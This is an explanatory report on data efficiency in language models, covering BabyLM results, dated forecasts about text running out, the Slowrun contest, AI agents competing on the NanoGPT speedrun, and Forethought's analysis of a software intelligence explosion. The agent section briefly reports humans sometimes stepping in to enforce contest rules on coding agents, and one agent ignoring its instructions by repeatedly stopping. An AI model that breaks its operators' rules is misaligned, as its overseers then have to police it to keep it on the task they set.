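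Giving models text more like what children hear has not closed the gap. Models trained on 4.3 million words of either child-related speech or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score. Neither arranging the text from simple to complex nor adding pictures consistently helped. In the 2024 challenge, no entry beat the baselines for models trained on both text and images, though the organizers acknowledge that the setup may have held entrants back.

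New methods have not always improved on earlier ones. In BabyLM's 100-million-word track in 2025, the winning entry for language tasks averaged 58.4, while the best GPT-BERT baseline, based on the previous year's winner, averaged 63.0. But BabyLM results probably understate what current algorithms can do, because the limit of ten passes over the data excludes the long training runs behind the Slowrun records.

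### Synapses and parameters

The human brain is also much larger than current models, if each synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) counts as a parameter. Vegesna and colleagues divide about 100 trillion synapses by 200 million tokens to get 500,000 parameters per token, which is 10 million times Chinchilla's ratio of one parameter per 20 tokens. They conclude that current networks are far too small, and that 30 trillion tokens require models with quintillions of parameters.

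Most of this difference is the data gap counted again. By Chinchilla's ratio, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have 1.5 trillion parameters, and the brain has only about 67 times as many synapses. The remaining factor of 150,000 is the difference in how much language the model and a person learn from. The comparison also counts synapses used for sight, movement and other brain functions, but only the tokens a person gets from language. If all the senses together supplied 100 billion tokens, the brain would have 1,000 synapses per token.

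A synapse is also a poor match for a parameter. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, while the brain needs separate connections to detect the same shape in different parts of the visual field. Counting synapses may therefore overstate the brain's effective size. But the count could also be an underestimate, because a single nerve cell can perform complicated calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cell, though much of the simulated detail may not matter for thinking.

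Even an exact conversion would not show that a larger model would learn as efficiently as a person. The brain's learning rule is unknown and probably differs from backpropagation, and scaling laws for current models suggest that size has only a limited benefit. The model and data terms of the loss are about equal at Chinchilla's optimum, so an infinitely large model, which has no model term, could have roughly double the data term at the same loss. With the corrected constants, it would need about one-seventh as much text (a reduction factor of 2.05^(1/0.366)).

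Patel calculates a limit of about a factor of 10 from the original constants and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. Repeated passes, stronger regularization and averaging could raise this limit, but the best multiplier measured on web text is only about 13. If the brain's size helps people learn from so little language, it probably does so together with a learning method that current models lack.

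## Forecasts, outcomes and the reasons for fast progress

Few people wrote down forecasts of data efficiency before 2026, and most published predictions are instead about how soon developers will run out of text. Q Labs, which did make forecasts for its contest, expected a tenfold gain in data efficiency, and this arrived within weeks. It also thought a hundredfold gain might be feasible by the end of 2026, but that is still far off. The early gains came quickly mainly because researchers had neglected the problem and had old methods and plenty of computation ready to apply to it.

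### How the forecasts turned out

The table lists dated forecasts relevant to data efficiency. Two of them, a 2022 analysis and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, follow Villalobos and colleagues' account.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Earlier analysis: good text will support models at most 1.6 times Chinchilla's size | By 2024, Llama 3 had trained on 11 times Chinchilla's text | Wrong |
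| November 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues: high-quality text will run out between 2023 and 2027, probably before 2026 | Training sets outgrew the estimated stock | Wrong about the stock |
| November 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues: all language data will run out between 2030 and 2050 | The 2024 version moved the date forward | Open |
| May 2023 | Muennighoff and colleagues: four passes are nearly as good as new text, and endless passes are worth at most 16 times the original | The first part held, but loss often rises long before the limit | Half right |
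| 2024 | Villalobos and colleagues: training sets will match the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032 | Companies do not publish the sizes needed to check | Open |
| By 2024 | Amodei: 10 percent chance that a lack of data stalls scaling | Scaling has continued | Consistent, but a single case can't test it |
| Early March 2026 | Q Labs: 10 times data efficiency is reachable soon | 10.1 times on March 19 | Right |
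| Early March 2026 | Q Labs: 100 times may be feasible by the end of the year | 12.9 times in June | Very unlikely |

### Why text did not run out on schedule

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 9 trillion words of high-quality text existed, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. They counted text such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and selected web pages as high-quality because it had passed some test of usefulness. At the time, the largest training sets had about 2 trillion words and were doubling in size every 16 months.

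At that rate, the largest training set would have reached 4.4 trillion words by April 2024. Llama 3, released that month, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words. Demand had therefore grown much faster than the trend, and a single training set was already larger than the central estimate of the whole stock, although not all of Llama 3's text would have met the 2022 definition of high quality. Training sets kept growing. Vegesna and colleagues use 30 trillion tokens as their example, or about 24 trillion words, which is above the top of the 2022 range.

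The estimate of the stock was evidently too low. Villalobos and colleagues had noted that better filtering of low-quality sources could prove them wrong. The earlier analysis was further off. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model 1.6 times its size needs about 2.2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 used almost seven times that.

The 2022 projections assumed no improvement in data efficiency. One extended the past growth of training sets, and the other applied Chinchilla's ratio to expected computing power. But the paper called lower data needs a "particularly likely" source of error, because other fields had seen large gains in data efficiency. It warned of a slowdown only if efficiency did not improve drastically and no new sources of data appeared.

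The 2024 version is harder to score. If training sets grew from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate Villalobos and colleagues measured, they would reach the estimated 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web in spring 2028. The date would be autumn 2026 with the low estimate of 130 trillion tokens, and around the end of 2029 with the high estimate of 2,100 trillion.

A better algorithm can reduce how much text developers need, but exponential growth in data use soon cancels the saving. Villalobos and colleagues allow for repeated passes over the same text stretching the stock by at most a factor of 5, which at this growth rate postpones the date it runs out by less than two years. Even a data multiplier of 12.9, if it held for frontier models, would postpone that date by only about three years. The forecast also assumes that current trends continue, which would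 no longer be true if developers responded to better algorithms by collecting less text. If the stock then lasted longer than forecast, that would not mean the forecasters had misjudged its size.

Algorithms matter to Amodei's estimate because it concerns the consequences of data scarcity. Forethought believes that the limited supply of good text slowed progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is consistent with Amodei's forecast, which gave a 90 percent chance that scaling would not stall.

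### What people expected from learning methods

Many readers took the law from Muennighoff and colleagues as a guide to how far repetition could go, though the paper did not present it as a forecast. Stern and colleagues still cited it as a guide in October 2026. For standard training, the finding about four epochs has held up well, but the ceiling was too high, since standard models overfit long before they reach it.

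Later methods can benefit from more repetition of the training data. The longer q0 run made 960 passes across five training runs and still improved on the shorter one. But its multiplier of 12.9 is below 16, the most generous reading of the 2023 ceiling, so that limit has not been exceeded on web text. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different baselines.

In September 2025, Kim and colleagues estimated the limit of their best recipe at 5.17 times on 200 million tokens. Nine months later, q0 reached 12.9 times on 100 million. This doesn't show that the estimate was too low, because the q0 figure uses a weaker baseline, nanochat, and the estimate covered only Kim and colleagues' recipe, not later methods.

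Q Labs made the only clear numerical forecast. It predicted a tenfold result and announced it about two weeks later, on March 19. Since then, the multiplier has risen only from 10.1 to 12.9. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is 11 percent of the distance from 10 to 100.

The current reference curve can't measure a hundredfold gain because it ends at 1.8 billion tokens, only 18 times the contest's 100 million. The multipliers of 18.8 and 19.9 that *q0* reports for one science test are already beyond that range. To measure a hundredfold gain, someone would have to train the reference model on 10 billion tokens and then match its loss with 100 million. If the curve kept its recent slope, that would require a loss of about 2.5. The contest has lowered the loss by 0.42 so far, and reaching 2.5 would require lowering it by another 0.49. The curve will probably flatten, though, so the target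 may be easier.

Multipliers are higher for some other kinds of data, such as 56 for molecules, but the forecast was about the contest's web text. Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.5 for mathematical text is also far below 100, and it depends on a generous comparison.

### Why the first gains came quickly

Much of the fast progress is explained by earlier neglect. While text was plentiful and computation scarce, developers had little reason to study repeated training. They kept the usual weight decay, which turned out to be about 30 times too low for large models on scarce text. If this explanation is right, retuning familiar settings should bring a large gain, and it did. The Slowrun's opening entry, mostly a large, well-regularized version of a known design, already had a multiplier of 3.9.

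Many of the later improvements also came from older work. Vegesna and colleagues trace both snapshot ensembles and the averaging of independently trained networks to papers from 2017. Q Labs' (2026) published contest records include links between early and late layers in the style of U-Net, a 2015 image network, and stochastic depth, a 2016 method that skips random layers during training. Contestants still had to find out which of these existing methods worked together on scarce text.

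A small contest makes this kind of search fast. The opening entry cost about $12 to train, so contestants could test an idea in an hour and share the code the same day. Contestants added attention gates to the one-hour track on March 3 and to the 15-minute and unlimited tracks the next day. They added a change called interleaved head attention to the one-hour track on April 13 and to the two-hour track the next day.

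Contestants also used far more computation. On the unlimited track, the multiplier rose from 3.9 to 12.1 by April 23, while GPU time rose about 350-fold. The one-hour track shows roughly how much progress was possible without a large increase in computation. Its multiplier rose from 3.9 to 6.1 by April 26, with only about a quarter more training time. On a logarithmic scale, this is 40 percent of the gain on the unlimited track. The rest required ensembles and longer training, so a developer without a large budget could not have achieved it.

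### What AI agents have added

AI agents now run many small training experiments on their own. The best public evidence of this comes from one track of the NanoGPT speedrun. In this track, the model and the text are fixed, and contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate. They try to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. If each step uses the same amount of fresh text, fewer steps mean less text, so this track is closer to a test of data efficiency than the timed track.

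Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with two coding agents, Codex (using GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (using Opus 4.7). The agents used 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 training runs. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

Both agents relied heavily on methods that people had just published. In one part of the experiment, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. In its first run, Claude spent about 22 hours idle because it kept stopping to ask for directions, against its instructions.

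The company then tested 18 models without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports 153 runs that started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By then, the human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
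| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

The models mostly found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results with several random seeds, removed changes that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad run or after a bug in their own code.

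The results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much the agents gained from published ideas. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other contestants' code, but only to 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. The August run was also much shorter and had less human help, so internet access does not explain the whole difference. Chance matters too, since two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after a day.

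Agents do less well on other tests. According to Prime Intellect, they recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress on NanoGPT-Bench, which gives them about 2.7 days without internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

The gains in this track are also small compared with the Slowrun's. Going from 3,290 steps to 2,600 amounts to a data multiplier of about 1.27, and it applies to a single pass over plentiful text. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from such a contest would work in large training runs, though *AutoData* (2026) notes that one such method, the optimizer Muon, came out of the speedrun and now competes with the long-dominant AdamW at that scale. But humans invented Muon, and nobody has shown that the agents' refinements also work in large runs.

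There is little sign that AI agents caused the Slowrun's rapid start. Its records list contributors by account name, so they don't show how much AI helped. The clearest case of AI-led work on learning from limited text is in BabyLM, where an AI research system developed the model that led the 10-million-word track in September 2026.

### Reasons to discount the pace

The choice of baseline makes the Slowrun's progress look faster than it was. When the contest opened, a reader of Q Labs' announcement asked why it used modded-nanogpt as its baseline, since contestants had optimized that code for speed. Another reader replied that modded-nanogpt was also much more data-efficient than the original NanoGPT. Both points are fair. The later switch to nanochat raised the reported multipliers further. On a single scale, contestants improved on the opening entry by a factor of 3.3, which is still a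 lot for four months.

The gains also slowed sharply. On the one-hour track, the loss fell by 0.107 in the first five days and by 0.100 over the next eight weeks. On the 15-minute track, more than half the total improvement came in the first four days. A new contest with an untuned starting point can produce very large gains at first. For example, in the contest for training without backpropagation, Q Labs reported a 4,000-fold speedup within ten days.

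Failed attempts mostly go unreported. The Slowrun's tables list only entries that set a record, so they don't show how many ideas contestants tried. Prime Intellect's logs give some idea of the number, since its agents needed about 10,000 runs to beat the human record by 60 steps. Leaving out failures makes progress look easier than it was and makes it hard to predict how much more effort the next gain will take, though it doesn't make a measured multiplier wrong.

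The history of language models is another reason for caution. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The post checks this estimate against nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance but costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. It suggests that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses by a writer who has never trained such models, but they agree with the experiments in which better text accounted for more progress than better training recipes.

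The post relates its estimate to an old dispute about machine learning. One side thinks researchers who take up a problem soon get close to the best performance possible with the available data and hardware. The other thinks a great many improvements remain, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but would take many thousands of person-years to find. The post favors the first view, which fits the Slowrun's fast start and later slowdown.

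The timed speedrun, however, shows that a contest can seem close to its limit when it isn't. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how one contestant cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short sequences of tokens. This was a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. Most of those had cut the time by only a few percent each, so extending the trend would not have predicted a sixfold speedup. The result concerns speed rather than data efficiency.

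### OpenAI's forecast for 2027

Pachocki forecast that AI could conceivably bring a wave of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. This is too hedged for any outcome to refute, and it isn't specifically about data efficiency, but it can still be compared with what ordinary scaling would produce.

If training computation keeps growing at its recent rate, scaling alone should lower the loss on OpenAI's code by another 0.04 to 0.09 in a year, from 0.76, depending on the irreducible loss. A drop within that range in 2027 would count against the forecast, while a much larger one would support it if OpenAI also showed that it had not simply used much more computation. The loss alone would not show whether better data efficiency caused the drop.

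AI's success in mathematics is only partial evidence for such a wave. A computer can check a formal proof, but a training method that works on small models might fail on large ones, and testing it at full scale is expensive. The speedrun agents did well because they could run thousands of small experiments.

### Whether data will limit AI that improves AI

In a September 2026 analysis, Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software while computing hardware grows slowly. Forethought defines its start as when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: too little data, data of too low quality, and no data about some skills.

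Forethought thinks such shortages could significantly delay the start. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose what to try. If reinforcement learning in one area does little to improve performance in others, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research.

Forethought expects two slowdowns once the explosion is under way. The first would come from a lack of training data on new ideas. Current models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of explanations of it and programs that use it, but nothing like that exists for a technique that AI has just invented. AI systems could write this material themselves, but that takes computation, and models often learn less from model-generated text than from human text.

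The second slowdown comes when AI surpasses human experts. Today, developers can improve training data by paying experts for demonstrations or by filtering out bad text. Past that point, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. Forethought would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

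According to the analysis, progress would still accelerate because the handicap is about the same at every stage. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. But the acceleration depends on the handicap staying about constant. If the first advance took no longer than before, the second took twice as long and the third took four times as long, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

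After the explosion, AI systems would still have to learn ordinary jobs. Forethought expects their learning algorithms to be at least as data-efficient as people by then, so they would need no more experience than a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, that would provide over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects exclusive deals and competition to overcome this. It expects most work in competitive industries to be automated within a year.

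This last stage depends on AI finding a far better learning algorithm. Forethought is unsure how much more data-efficient language models have become so far, and whether training from scratch will ever match human data efficiency. It also considers in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods, and expects some combination to succeed. It argues that an algorithm developed on digital tasks should then work on others, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, though a network trained on one can't play the other. The results of Satheesh and colleagues support this argument, since nearly the same recipe worked on molecules, DNA and crystals.

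The Slowrun also shows a weakness in the argument. Forethought treats software progress as needing less computation and less data for the same result, but Slowrun contestants achieved a 12-fold saving in data by using on the order of 100 times as much computation. Computation would be the scarce resource during a software intelligence explosion, so methods like these would help much less. Forethought says a shortage of computation could prevent the acceleration, but it counts this as a separate problem.

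Forethought's case would be stronger if agents invented methods that beat human records without access to recent human ideas, which Prime Intellect's agents have not done. It would also be stronger if models could learn a new technique from a few AI-written papers as well as they learn older ones from millions of human texts, or if researchers found methods that save data without using more computation. The case would be weaker if data multipliers shrank on larger collections of text, or if each new technique were harder for models to learn than the last because less had been written about it.
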